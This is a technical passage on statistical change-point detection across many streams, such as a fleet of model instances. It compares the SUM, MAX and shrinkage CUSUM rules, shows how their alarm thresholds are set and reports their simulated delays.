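Suppose an update reaches five instances at hours 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each instance adds 0.5 an hour to the sum once it has changed, so the late ones together contribute 10 less than if all five had changed at hour 0. With all five changed, the sum grows by 2.5 an hour, and the alarm therefore comes about four hours later, which is the average lag. Xie and Siegmund (2013) note in *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection* that the rule, which tolerates staggered changes, loses efficiency when all the affected streams change at once, because it makes no use of that fact.

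By Mei's theorem, the SUM rule minimises the detection delay for every possible set of affected streams as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. To bound the delay, let $J$ be the total KL information of the changed streams, which is 2.5 an hour for five changed instances. No CUSUM is negative, and the CUSUM of a changed stream is at least the sum of its log-likelihood ratios since the change. The sum of all the CUSUMs is therefore at least the sum of these ratios over the changed streams, which grows by $J$ an hour on average, so the delay is at most about $a/J$. No rule can do better than $\log\gamma/J$ to first order. The rest of the proof consists of showing that $a$ need not be much larger than $\log\gamma$.

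### The threshold for the sum

Because a normal CUSUM reaches $x$ in any given hour with probability at most $e^{-x}$, it tends to be smaller than an exponential random variable with mean 1, which exceeds $x$ with exactly that probability. For independent streams, the sum of $K$ CUSUMs likewise tends to be smaller than the sum of $K$ such exponentials, and the latter reaches $a$ with probability

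$$p(a) = e^{-a}\left(1 + a + \frac{a^2}{2!} + \cdots + \frac{a^{K-1}}{(K-1)!}\right).$$

The chance of a false alarm within $x$ hours is at most $x\,p(a)$, so the ARL is at least $x(1 - x\,p(a))$. Choosing the best $x$ gives $1/(4p(a))$. Mei's bound, which Liu and colleagues extend to their own rules, removes the factor of 4:

$$\text{ARL} \ge \frac{1}{p(a)} = \frac{e^a}{1 + a + \frac{a^2}{2!} + \cdots + \frac{a^{K-1}}{(K-1)!}} .$$

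If $K$ is fixed and $a$ is very large, the last term of the denominator outweighs all the others. Setting the bound equal to $\gamma$ and taking logarithms then gives

$$a \approx \log\gamma + (K-1)\log a - \log (K-1)! .$$

As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the factorial term stays constant and $\log a$ approaches $\log\log\gamma$ in relative terms, which leaves the asymptotic threshold

$$a = \log\gamma + (K-1)\log\log\gamma .$$

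For $K = 100$ and $\gamma = 5000$ this is 8.5 + 212, or about 221. Liu and colleagues found a threshold of 88.66 by simulation, and Xie and Siegmund found 88.5 in their own simulations.

Most of the gap comes from the two simplifications in the last step. Solving the bound exactly gives a threshold of about 139. At that value $\log a$ is 4.9 but $\log\log\gamma$ is only 2.1, a difference that adds up to 277 over 99 terms. The formula also drops a factorial term, $\log 99! \approx 359$. Both errors are far larger than the threshold, but they partly cancel.

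The rest of the gap, from 139 down to 88.66, exists because real CUSUMs tend to be smaller than exponential variables. A normal CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1 is zero in just over half of all hours, and its long-run average is 0.53. The sum of 100 of them averages about 53, with a standard deviation of 9, whereas the sum of 100 exponentials would average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Liu and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that treats the sum as normally distributed and sets the threshold $z$ standard deviations above the mean, where a standard normal variable exceeds $z$ with probability $1/\gamma$. Here $z$ is 3.54, which gives a threshold of about 85.

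| How the threshold is found | Threshold for K = 100, γ = 5000 |
|---|---|
| Asymptotic formula | 221 |
| Mei's bound, solved exactly | 139 |
| Normal approximation, exponentials in place of CUSUMs | 135 |
| Normal approximation, actual CUSUMs | 85 |
| Simulation by Liu and colleagues | 88.66 |

A threshold of 139 would give far fewer false alarms than the operator asked for and a correspondingly long delay. Guarantees of this type are still in use. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, add random noise to the sum so that the time of the alarm reveals little about any single reading. Their bound on the ARL applies only to thresholds above $K+1$, which for 100 streams is already higher than the threshold the rule needs without noise.

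Simulation is the safer way to set the threshold. The time to a false alarm is roughly exponential, so Xie and Siegmund sometimes simulate only long enough for 5% or 10% of runs to raise one. For an ARL of 5,000 hours, 10% of normal runs should raise an alarm within about 527 hours.

*Precise False Alarm Rate of the SUM-CUSUM Scheme for High-Dimensional Streaming Data* (2025) derives the false alarm rate as the number of streams goes to infinity, and improves on a threshold that Mei hypothesised in 2010. This should help most with fleets too large to simulate easily. However, a more accurate threshold does not remove the noise that slows the SUM rule when few instances change.

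### The noise from unchanged instances

When one of 100 instances changes, the other 99 contribute about 53 to the sum on average. To lift the average total to 88.66, the changed instance's statistic has to reach 36, more than three times the 11.27 that the MAX rule requires. It grows by 0.5 an hour, so this takes about 72 hours. Random swings in the other 99 statistics usually trigger the alarm sooner, and the simulated delay is 52.1 hours, compared with 23.3 for MAX.

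The delay comes from the total's fluctuations around its average of 53, because the threshold has to lie well above them. The average itself adds no delay, since the operator can allow for it. With five changed instances, the total rises by 2.5 an hour and covers the gap of roughly 35 between its usual value and the threshold in about 14 hours, so the two rules have nearly the same delay.

Fluctuations in the sum grow with the square root of $K$. For 1,000 instances the gap would be about 100, so a single changed instance would need around 200 hours to close it, while the MAX rule would need about 28 hours. By the same rough calculation, the two rules would perform equally well at about 13 changed instances, up from five. *Efficient Global Monitoring Statistics for High-Dimensional Data* (2017) concludes that neither rule is robust, because the operator doesn't know in advance how many streams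 will change.

### What the optimality theorem means for a large fleet

Mei's theorem covers every set of affected streams, including a single one, and yet the SUM rule takes more than twice as long as the MAX rule to detect a change in one instance. The explanation lies in what "optimal" means here. Fellouris and Sokolov distinguish two grades of asymptotic optimality. A rule is first-order optimal if the ratio of its delay to the best possible delay tends to 1 as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. It is second-order optimal if the difference between the two delays stays bounded. The SUM rule is only first-order optimal. Its guaranteed delay is approximately

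$$\frac{\log\gamma + (K-1)\log\log\gamma}{J},$$

and the second term can grow without limit as long as it grows more slowly than the first.

With 100 streams, the first term exceeds the second only when $\gamma$ is above about $10^{278}$ hours. At $\gamma = 5000$, the second term is 25 times the first. For five changed instances, the first-order formula gives a best possible delay of 3.4 hours, the guarantee for the SUM rule is 88 hours, and the simulated delay is 14.7 hours. The theory also implies that the SUM rule is five times as fast as the MAX rule in this case, but MAX was slightly faster in the simulations. Wang and Mei (2013), in *Large-Scale Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection via Shrinkage Post-Change Estimation*, write that first-order results of this kind have "little practical meaning for large K".

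Xie and Siegmund point out another limit of the theorem: the rule is no longer asymptotically optimal if the assumed distributions are wrong.

A better proof would not necessarily remove the dependence on $K$. Halme and Koivunen quote a lower bound for the case where the size of the shift in every stream is unknown. For any rule, some combination of shifts has a delay that, multiplied by its KL information, is at least

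$$\log\gamma + \frac{K}{2}\log\log\gamma$$

up to a bounded term. For 100 streams and $\gamma = 5000$, the two terms are 8.5 and 107. The bound is itself asymptotic, so these figures are only indicative, but they suggest that a rule designed to handle every possible combination of shifts pays heavily for it.

Mei asked in 2010 whether some rule could replace the coefficient $K$ in the second term with a smaller number and remain first-order optimal. Wang and Mei partially answer this by assuming that every real shift exceeds a known minimum size and setting any estimated shift below that minimum to zero. The coefficient then falls from $K$ to the number of streams that have changed, or from 100 to 5 in the example. They conjecture that no rule can reduce it further for normally distributed data.

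## Shrinking each statistic before adding

Wang and Mei shrink the estimated shifts that go into the detection statistic. Liu and colleagues instead leave the local detectors unchanged and shrink the local statistics just before adding them up. Zhang and Mei develop the theory of the same rule in *Asymptotic Statistical Properties of Communication-Efficient Quickest Detection Schemes in Sensor Networks* and trace the idea to a 2011 conference paper by Mei.

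The rule, SUM-shrinkage, passes each local statistic through a function $h$ that is never negative. It raises a global alarm when the total reaches a threshold $a$:

$$G_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h(W_{k,n}), \qquad T(a) = \min\{n \ge 1 : G_n \ge a\}.$$

The local statistic can be a CUSUM, the Lorden-Pollak version for an unknown shift, or any other statistic that measures evidence on the scale of a log-likelihood ratio. Liu and colleagues also tried the logarithm of the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic and found that it performed similarly.

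### Hard, soft and order thresholding

Hard thresholding keeps a local statistic in full if it reaches the censoring level $b$, and otherwise counts it as zero:

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge b \\ 0 & \text{if } x < b. \end{cases}$$

Soft thresholding subtracts $b$ from every statistic and counts negative results as zero:

$$h(x) = \max(x - b,\, 0).$$

Order thresholding has no censoring level. It keeps the $r$ largest statistics, whatever their size, and drops the rest.

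Suppose five instances have the local statistics 0, 0.6, 1.8, 2.5 and 5.1. With $b = \log 10 \approx 2.3$ and $r = 3$, the rules give these totals:

| Rule | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0, 0.6, 1.8, 2.5, 5.1 | 10.0 |
| Hard | 0, 0, 0, 2.5, 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Soft | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Top 3 | 0, 0, 1.8, 2.5, 5.1 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 5.1 only | 5.1 |

Each rule has its own threshold, so a small total does not by itself make the soft rule less sensitive. The more important difference is how much each total changes when one statistic changes slightly. If the fourth statistic falls from 2.5 to 2.2 in the next hour, the hard total falls from 7.6 to 5.1, while the soft total falls only from 3.0 to 2.8. Liu and colleagues report that soft thresholding often has shorter delays than hard thresholding, and mention that the soft-thresholding function is continuous.

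The MAX and SUM rules are special or limiting cases of the thresholding rules. Hard and soft thresholding both give the SUM rule when $b = 0$. Hard thresholding becomes the MAX rule when $b$ equals the alarm threshold $a$, because it then counts only values large enough to raise the alarm by themselves. Order thresholding is the MAX rule when $r = 1$ and the SUM rule when $r = K$. Soft thresholding approaches the MAX rule as $b$ rises and $a$ shrinks towards zero, because any single statistic that exceeds $b$ is then enough to raise the alarm.

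Ten hours after five instances in the fleet of 100 have shifted by 1, their CUSUMs are around 5 each. The plain sum is then about 75, of which 50 comes from the 95 unchanged instances, and it will take about five more hours to reach its threshold of 88.66. Soft thresholding at $\log 10$ reduces the changed instances' contribution from 25 to 13.5, but it reduces the unchanged instances' contribution from 50 to about 5. The new total is roughly 19 and will reach its threshold of 21.56 in about an hour.

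### The censoring level as a guess about how many will change

Liu and colleagues derive soft thresholding from a simple model in which each stream changes with probability $\pi$, independently of the others. Let $Z_k$ be 1 if stream $k$ has changed and 0 if it has not, and treat $W_{k,n}$ as the log-likelihood ratio in favour of a change in that stream.

A changed stream contributes $\log\pi + W_{k,n}$ to the log-likelihood, and an unchanged one contributes $\log(1-\pi)$. If nothing has changed, every stream contributes $\log(1-\pi)$. The difference between the two cases is

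$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} Z_k \left( W_{k,n} - \log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \right).$$

Nobody observes the $Z_k$, so Liu and colleagues choose the values that make the expression largest. Each term can be maximised separately: $Z_k$ should be 1 if the bracket is positive and 0 if it is negative. The maximum is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left( W_{k,n} - \log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},\; 0 \right),$$

which is soft thresholding with $b = \log((1-\pi)/\pi)$.

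This amounts to searching all $2^{100}$ possible sets of changed instances, but it takes only 100 subtractions because each CUSUM is maximised separately over its own starting point. If a rule requires all the streams in a set to change at the same time, the search cannot be split by stream in this way. Because $W_{k,n}$ is itself a maximum over possible change points, the total is not a true likelihood ratio, and Liu and colleagues call the argument semi-Bayesian.

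If the operator expects five of 100 instances to change, $\pi$ is 0.05 and $b$ is $\log 19 \approx 2.94$. If the operator expects only one to change, $b$ is $\log 99 \approx 4.60$. If the operator expects half the fleet to change, $\pi$ is 0.5 and $b$ is zero, so the plain sum is the natural choice.

### The censoring level as a limit on reports

The other way to choose $b$ comes from sensor networks, where sensors run on batteries and each transmission shortens their lives. A sensor can keep its local statistic to itself until it reaches $b$ and stay silent otherwise. The centre then has to decide what to make of the silence. If it counts a silent sensor as zero, it is using hard thresholding. If it assumes the highest value that a silent sensor could have, which is $b$, the total is

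$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(W_{k,n},\, b) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(W_{k,n} - b,\, 0) + Kb .$$

The last term is constant, so this is soft thresholding with a different alarm threshold.

Since an unchanged CUSUM is at or above $b$ with probability at most $e^{-b}$, the operator can let at most a share $\eta$ of the unchanged streams report, on average, by setting

$$b = \log\frac{1}{\eta}.$$

This gives $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for $\eta = 0.1$ and $\log 100 \approx 4.61$ for $\eta = 0.01$. The bound is higher than the actual probability, which for a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1 is about $0.56\,e^{-b}$ by a standard approximation, once $b$ is above 2 or so. So with $b = \log 10$, five or six of 100 unchanged instances report in a typical hour, while the bound allows ten.

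The two readings give nearly the same censoring level when the shares are small. With $\pi = \eta = 0.05$, the levels are 2.94 and 3.00. This is convenient because Liu and colleagues point out that the true $\pi$ is often unknown, while the operator may well have a preferred $\eta$. But the operator can't infer from a limit on network traffic how many streams a change will affect, and choosing $b$ when that number is unknown is a separate problem.

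In the sensor setting, thresholding can reduce transmission with almost no increase in detection delay. With hard thresholding at $b = 0.5$, at most 61% of unchanged sensors transmit at any time, and the simulated delays match those of the plain sum to within sampling error. At $b = \log 100$, at most 1% transmit, and the delays for one to ten changed sensors are shorter than the plain sum's.

For a fleet of models this saving probably matters little, since sending one number an hour from each instance uses very little bandwidth. If instances report only large statistics, an operator also can't tell a quiet instance from a crashed one. The operator could instead collect every local statistic and shrink them centrally, which gives the same alarms and also shows which instances have stopped reporting. The reason to shrink would then be to reduce noise.

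Order thresholding does not save communication in the same way, because finding the $r$ largest statistics requires comparing them across instances. Liu and colleagues therefore also test a combination, in which instances send only statistics above $b$ and the centre adds the ten largest it receives. With $b = \log 100$, the combination had exactly the same simulated delays as ordinary hard thresholding, because more than ten reports at once are very rare at that threshold.

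### Larger fleets and unlike instances

The formula $b = \log(1/\eta)$ does not depend on the fleet size $K$, which Liu and colleagues regard as attractive to practitioners. But a fixed share of a larger fleet means more unchanged instances above the censoring level. At $b = \log 100$, a fleet of 1,000 has about six at any time, and a fleet of 100 has about one every other hour.

To hold the noise constant, $b$ has to rise with $\log K$. For 1,000 instances, setting $b = \log 1000 \approx 6.91$ reduces the number of false reports to that of the smaller fleet, so the alarm threshold stays about the same. Each changed instance then needs another $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ units of evidence to reach the higher censoring level, which takes 4.6 hours at 0.5 units an hour. By a rough calculation, the delay for a single changed instance is about 29 hours, compared with 28 for the MAX rule and 200 for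 the plain sum.

Instances may also differ in how informative their scores are. Liu and colleagues then give stream $k$ its own censoring level,

$$b_k = \frac{I_k}{I_1 + \cdots + I_K}\, b ,$$

where $I_k$ is the KL information of a change in that stream and $b$ is now a common constant for the whole system. A changed stream gains $I_k$ per reading on average, so it needs $b_k / I_k$ readings to reach its censoring level. This ratio is the same for every stream, so all the changed streams start to report at about the same time.

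Oddly, this arrangement makes the more informative instances take as long to report as the less informative ones. Suppose half the instances would shift by 1 and half by 0.5, so their KL information is 0.5 and 0.125. If the censoring level is $\log 10$ for the less informative half, it is four times as high, or 9.2, for the more informative half. Both then take about 18 hours to report. With a common level of $\log 10$, the more informative instances would report in less than five hours, and the bound on false reports would still hold, because $e^{-b}$ does not depend on the KL information.

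Zhang and Mei describe their weights as sufficient, but perhaps not necessary, for good theoretical properties. The proof works because the weights line up the reporting times. For a mixed fleet at realistic false alarm rates, a common censoring level looks like the better starting point, though none of their simulations include streams that differ from one another.

### Simulated delays

Liu and colleagues compare twelve versions of these rules, including MAX and SUM, on 100 independent streams with CUSUMs tuned to the true shift of 1. They set each alarm threshold for an ARL of about 5,000 and averaged the delay over 2,500 simulated runs. The table has six of the twelve versions, with delays in readings:

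| Rule | Alarm threshold | 1 changed | 5 changed | 10 changed | 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 11.27 | 23.3 | 14.4 | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| SUM | 88.66 | 52.1 | 14.7 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| Top 10 | 44.11 | 34.1 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Hard, b = log 100 | 26.31 | 39.8 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Soft, b = log 10 | 21.56 | 33.9 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Soft, b = log 100 | 8.29 | 25.2 | 11.1 | 8.4 | 5.2 |

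The standard errors are at most 0.35 for one changed stream and at most 0.07 for five or more, so the differences of 0.1 in the column for five changed streams are too small to distinguish from sampling error.

MAX is fastest for one changed stream and SUM for 50, while the shrinkage rules are fastest in between. With five changed streams, shrinking detects the change about three hours sooner than either older rule. Liu and colleagues write that MAX is best for one to three changed streams, but in their results it is best only for one. With three, soft thresholding at $\log 100$ takes 13.8 readings and MAX takes 16.3.

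An operator who does not know how many instances will change can compare the rules by how far each can fall behind the best of the twelve. Soft thresholding at $\log 100$ is never more than 2.4 readings behind, whether one stream changes or all 100. The largest gap is about 7 readings for MAX, about 11 for the top-10 rule and for soft thresholding at $\log 10$, and almost 29 for SUM. Soft thresholding at $\log 100$ has a larger relative loss when every stream changes, taking 4.4 readings against the best rule's 2.0, but for most purposes a two-hour delay matters less to an operator than a delay of a day.

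The top-10 rule matches soft thresholding at $\log 10$ almost exactly when up to ten streams change and does slightly worse when more change. Liu and colleagues chose $r = 10$ to suit the case in which ten streams change, but soft thresholding does just as well in that case without a preset number of streams.

Banerjee and Fellouris (2016) instead raise an alarm when the $r$-th largest statistic passes a threshold. Zhang and Mei consider this rule equivalent to summing the $r$ largest statistics for large $\gamma$ if exactly $r$ streams change, but less robust if fewer do. With fewer than $r$ changed streams, the $r$-th largest statistic belongs to an unchanged stream, so the alarm is raised only when that statistic passes the threshold by chance.

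### Why the censoring level matters so much

Most of the pattern in the table follows from a rough formula. A changed stream first has to climb to $b$, which takes about $b/I$ readings. After that, $m$ changed streams together raise the total by $mI$ per reading, and they have to lift it from its normal average $\mu$ to the threshold $a$:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{b}{I} + \frac{a - \mu}{mI} .$$

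For soft thresholding at $\log 10$, $\mu$ is about 5.6. With $I = 0.5$, the formula gives delays of 36.5, 11.0 and 7.8 readings for one, five and ten changed streams, and the simulated delays are 33.9, 11.2 and 7.5. At $\log 100$, the formula gives 24.7 for one changed stream, against 25.2 in the simulation. The formula overestimates the delay when many streams change and the censoring level is high, because it ignores the changed streams that reach $b$ early by chance.

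Only the second part of the delay gets shorter as more streams change. Raising $b$ from $\log 10$ to $\log 100$ lengthens the first part from 4.6 to 9.2 readings, however many streams change. It also cuts the distance from $\mu$ to $a$ from 16 to less than 8, which saves 16 readings if one stream changes but only about a third of a reading if 50 do.

At the same censoring level, soft thresholding takes 25.2 readings to detect a change in a single stream, compared with 39.8 for hard thresholding. An unchanged stream that crosses $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ immediately adds at least 4.6 to the total under the hard rule, but only its excess over 4.6, about 1 on average, under the soft rule. The hard rule therefore needs a threshold of 26.31 for the total, compared with 8.29 for the soft rule.

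However, the hard rule adds 4.6 more than the soft rule for every changed stream above the censoring level, so four such streams make up the difference of 18 between the thresholds. In the simulation, hard thresholding needs slightly more changed streams to overtake soft thresholding, somewhere between five and eight, because not all of them have crossed the level by the time of the alarm.

The table somewhat understates the plain sum's advantage when many instances change, because the simulated change is present from the first reading, when all the local statistics are zero. This is the worst case for every rule in the table, but it delays the plain sum most. In a fleet that has run for a while, the plain sum is already about 53 and needs only another 36 to raise an alarm. If all 100 instances then change, it gains 50 an hour and will usually raise an alarm within the first hour, compared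 with 2.0 readings in the simulation. The shrunken totals have much lower averages before a change, so starting from zero delays them less. When only one or a few instances change, the effect is small, because the background has built up long before the alarm.

Shrinking helps more when the shift is unknown, because the Lorden-Pollak statistics of unchanged streams are noisier. When Liu and colleagues replaced the known-shift CUSUMs with two-sided Lorden-Pollak statistics, the unshrunken sum's delay in detecting one changed stream rose from 52.1 to 75.0 readings, while the delay with soft thresholding at $\log 100$ rose only from 25.2 to 29.0. With five changed streams, the unshrunken sum took 25.2 readings and soft thresholding took 14.2.

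An operator can reduce false alarms with little added delay. With soft thresholding at $\log 100$ and five changed streams, raising the ARL from 5,000 to 50,000 hours (more than five years) added 1.8 readings to the delay.

### Setting the alarm threshold

If the streams are independent, the shrunken total is a sum of $K$ independent terms, and the rule of thumb used for the plain sum applies again:

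$$a = \mu + z\sigma ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the total in normal running, and $z$ is again 3.54 for $\gamma = 5000$.

Take soft thresholding at $b = \log 10$, and treat the bound $e^{-x}$ on the tail of an unchanged CUSUM as exact. Each stream is then above the censoring level with probability 0.1, and its excess over the level is an exponential variable with mean 1 and mean square 2. One stream contributes 0.1 to the mean of the total, and its variance is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1^2 = 0.19$. For 100 streams the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.36$, so

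$$a = 10 + 3.54 \times 4.36 \approx 25.4 .$$

Liu and colleagues found by simulation that a threshold of 21.56 is enough. A threshold of 25.4 would also be safe, but it would add about an hour and a half to the detection delay when five instances have changed and almost eight hours when only one has.

The same formula sets the threshold too low at $b = \log 100$. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the formula gives about 6.0, while the simulated threshold is 8.29. With a threshold of 6.0, the ARL would be about 750 hours, and the operator would get a false alarm roughly once a month instead of once every seven months.

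The error comes from the normal approximation. At this censoring level, usually at most one or two unchanged streams exceed $b$. The total is therefore zero in many hours and occasionally large, which gives it a much longer upper tail than a normal distribution. Liu and colleagues expect the approximation to work when shrinkage keeps most of the non-zero values, and recommend a compound Poisson process when it keeps very few. In that model, a random number of streams exceed $b$ and each adds a random excess to the total.

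One can also keep the exponential tails and drop the normal approximation. The number of unchanged streams above the censoring level then has a binomial distribution, and the sum of $j$ exponential excesses has a known tail, so the total reaches $a$ with probability

$$p(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \binom{K}{j}\, \eta^j (1-\eta)^{K-j}\; e^{-a} \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \frac{a^i}{i!} , \qquad \eta = e^{-b} .$$

Setting $p(a)$ equal to $1/\gamma$ gives the thresholds in the third column:

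| Censoring level | Normal approximation | Exact tail | Simulation by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| log 10 | 25.4 | about 31 | 21.56 |
| log 100 | 6.0 | about 11 | 8.29 |

The exact tail is too high in both cases, as expected, because real CUSUMs exceed any level less often than the exponential bound allows. The normal approximation was safe at $\log 10$ only because its error was smaller than that overestimate.

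Formal guarantees cost more. Liu and colleagues bound the ARL with Chebyshev's inequality, and for soft thresholding at $\log 10$ their general bound guarantees an ARL of 5,000 at a threshold of about 39. Zhang and Mei prove that

$$a = \left( \sqrt{\log(4\gamma) + K - K e^{-b_k}} + \sqrt{K} \right)^2$$

is enough for any of their rules, where $b_k$ is the censoring level of each stream. For $b_k = \log 10$ this is about 400, eighteen times the simulated value for soft thresholding. The formula even rises with the censoring level, although the threshold actually needed falls.

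Simulation is therefore the sensible way to set the threshold here too, and it takes little computing time. Finding a threshold for an ARL of 5,000, with 2,500 runs on 100 streams, took Liu and colleagues about eight minutes on an ordinary laptop from around 2013, and an ARL of 50,000 took about an hour. The threshold's accuracy depends on how well the simulation matches the fleet's normal behaviour. If a real fleet's instances do not vary independently, neither the formulas nor a simulation of independent streams gives the right threshold.

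### How far the optimality theorem reaches

Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of streams, SUM-shrinkage with hard thresholding meets the false alarm requirement with the same asymptotic threshold as the plain sum. Its guaranteed delay is also the same, apart from a bounded term and a term of order $\sqrt{b}$, where $b$ is the common constant from the weighting formula. The rule is therefore first-order optimal for every set of changed streams. The streams can change at different times, as long as the time between the first and the last change is small compared with $\log\gamma$. For order thresholding, the result holds only if at most $r$ streams change.

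The false alarm half of the proof relies on the fact that hard thresholding never makes the total larger. With the same $a$, it cannot raise an alarm before the plain sum does, so the plain sum's guarantee also applies to it. The other half deals only with the changed streams and the time it takes for each one to pass its censoring level and for their combined evidence to reach $a$.

This argument cannot show that shrinking helps. It uses the same threshold for the shrunken rule as for the plain sum, but in practice the whole benefit of shrinking comes from allowing a lower threshold. The bound on the delay is smallest at $b = 0$, which is the plain sum.

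The theorem also requires that $a - b$ go to infinity, and Liu and colleagues consider this condition for a large number of streams. The threshold for the plain sum is then about $K + z\sqrt{K}$, and the common constant for identical streams is $b = K\log(1/\eta)$. The difference can grow with $K$ only if $\log(1/\eta)$ is at most 1, so at least $1/e$, or 36.8%, of the unchanged streams must be allowed to report. Below that share, they write, it is unclear whether their rules can still effectively detect every possible set of changed streams. They add that the rules may no longer attain the lower bound on the delay when $K$ and $\gamma$ grow together.

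The two useful settings in the simulation, $\log 10$ and $\log 100$, lie outside that range because they allow at most 10% and 1% to report, respectively. The only positive setting inside the range is $b = 0.5$, where hard thresholding performs no better than the plain sum.

Zhang and Mei extend the theory to a growing number of streams, $K$. If $K$ is small compared with $\log\gamma$, the delay for $m$ changed streams is still about $\log\gamma/(mI)$. If $K$ is much larger than $\log\gamma$, their bound on the delay becomes $K/(mI)$. A fleet of 100 with $\gamma = 5000$ is closer to the second case, since $\log\gamma$ is only 8.5. For five changed instances, the bound is 40 hours, while the simulated delays are around 11 hours. The bound grows in proportion to $K$, but the delay of the MAX rule grows only with $\log K$, so the theory does not justify preferring shrinking to the MAX rule for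 a large fleet. The evidence for shrinking comes from the simulations and the simple arithmetic that explains them.

### Moving windows and rank weights

In *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks*, Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead (2024) keep the two thresholds but change the local statistic. They object that the earlier rules either assume a known shift or lose power by estimating it. Each sensor sums the deviations of its last $h$ readings from the normal mean and takes the absolute value, so the size and direction of the shift need not be known. It sends the result to the centre only if that result exceeds a local threshold, and the centre takes the square root of the sum of the squared values it receives.

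They also control false alarms differently, by limiting the probability of any false alarm during a fixed monitoring period to 5%. They object to the ARL because a few very long runs can keep the average high even when many false alarms come early.

Raising the local threshold reduces the number of messages but lengthens the delay, mostly for small shifts. A longer window can restore the lost detection power. With a window of 100 readings, 100 sensors together sent only about 0.03 messages per time step. When ten sensors shifted by 1, the delay was 63 readings. When they shifted by 0.5, the average delay was about 3,770 readings out of a maximum of 5,000, so the method missed the change in most runs.

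The failure comes from the window, because the statistic stops growing once the window contains only changed readings. Scaled by $\sqrt{h}$, it levels off at 5 for a shift of 0.5, and the weights that Yang and colleagues use to limit false alarms over a long period reduce this to about 2.5 by the time of the change. The local threshold was 3.44, so the statistics of most changed sensors stayed below it permanently. A CUSUM with an upward drift eventually passes any censoring level, so it is the safer local statistic for small, persistent shifts.

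*A Mixture-of-Experts Framework for Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Chen, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the censoring level with weights based on rank. It sorts the local Shiryaev-Roberts statistics from largest to smallest and multiplies each by a function of its rank, which gives the largest the lowest weight. The "experts" in the title are the streams' own detectors and are unrelated to mixture-of-experts neural networks.

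These statistics are on the scale of the likelihood ratio, not its logarithm. A CUSUM of 10 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 22,000 and one of 5 to about 150, so the largest statistic dominates an unweighted sum. The weights seem to do the reverse of shrinking because the exponential scale already suppresses weak evidence, and they restore some of it.

In their simulation, with 100 streams, a shift of 0.5 and an ARL of 1,000, the best weights again depended on how many streams changed:

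| Weight of rank k | 3 changed | 10 changed | 50 changed | 100 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + k) | 47.2 | 33.9 | 21.9 | 17.6 |
| k | 47.4 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| k² | 59.8 | 38.2 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| k⁴ | 108.0 | 70.9 | 16.0 | 7.8 |

The linear weights come from a 2026 comparison by Zhang, Alexopoulos and Mei in which, according to Chen and colleagues, these weights generally beat the plain sum and most other rules. They need no tuning and are close to the best of these options for up to 20 changed streams. Chen and colleagues did not run SUM-shrinkage in the same simulation. They also used a smaller shift and a lower ARL than Liu and colleagues, so the delays from the two papers cannot be compared directly.

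They leave to future work a rule that adjusts its weights as data arrive. Halme and Koivunen describe an existing method that adapts more simply. It applies hard thresholds at several levels in parallel, but to likelihood ratios that the centre computes rather than to statistics already computed locally.

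## Combining likelihoods over the possible sets of changed streams

The main objection to SUM-shrinkage is that it combines finished CUSUMs, which have already lost some information. If a single event causes all the changes, the changed streams share one change point, but each CUSUM has its own start time. In an unchanged stream, that start time is where the latest run of high readings began, which inflates the stream's contribution to the sum.

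Write $L_k(s,n)$ for the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of stream $k$ from reading $s$ to reading $n$, and let a plus sign turn negative values into zero. The plain sum of CUSUMs and a rule with a common start time are then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{s}\, L_k(s,n)^+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{s}\, \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(s,n)^+ .$$

The plain sum and the common-start rule differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum, as Fellouris and Sokolov point out, but the order greatly affects the noise. Ten hours after five of 100 instances have changed, those five add about 25 to the plain sum, and the 95 unchanged CUSUMs add about 50. If all the instances were counted only from the hour of the change, the five would still add about 25, but the other 95 would add about 7. Because the hour of the change is unknown, a common-start rule has to compare many start times at every reading and cannot run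 on one stored number per stream.

### Every possible set at once

For a set $A$ of streams, the evidence that all of them changed at $s$ is $L_A(s,n)$, the sum of $L_k(s,n)$ over the streams in $A$. Fellouris and Sokolov give each set a weight $p_A$, with weights that add up to 1, and either maximise or average over the sets. The maximised rule raises an alarm when

$$\max_{s}\, \max_{A}\, \big[L_A(s,n) + \log p_A\big] \ge b ,$$

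and the averaged rule when

$$\max_{s}\, \sum_{A} p_A\, e^{L_A(s,n)} \ge e^{b} .$$

Setting $b = \log\gamma$ gives both rules an ARL of at least $\gamma$. A weighted average of likelihood ratios is itself a likelihood ratio, so Lorden's construction of a detector from repeated tests applies to the averaged rule. The maximised rule cannot raise an alarm earlier than the averaged rule, because its statistic is one term of the averaged rule's sum of positive numbers and so cannot exceed that sum.

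The bound on the delay is just as short to prove. If the streams in $A$ change, both rules raise an alarm no later than a CUSUM built for exactly that set with the threshold $\log\gamma + \log(1/p_A)$. Up to a bounded term, the delay is therefore at most

$$\frac{\log\gamma + \log(1/p_A)}{I_A},$$

where $I_A$ is the total KL information of the changed streams. The extra term does not grow with $\gamma$, so both rules, unlike the plain sum, are second-order optimal for every set.

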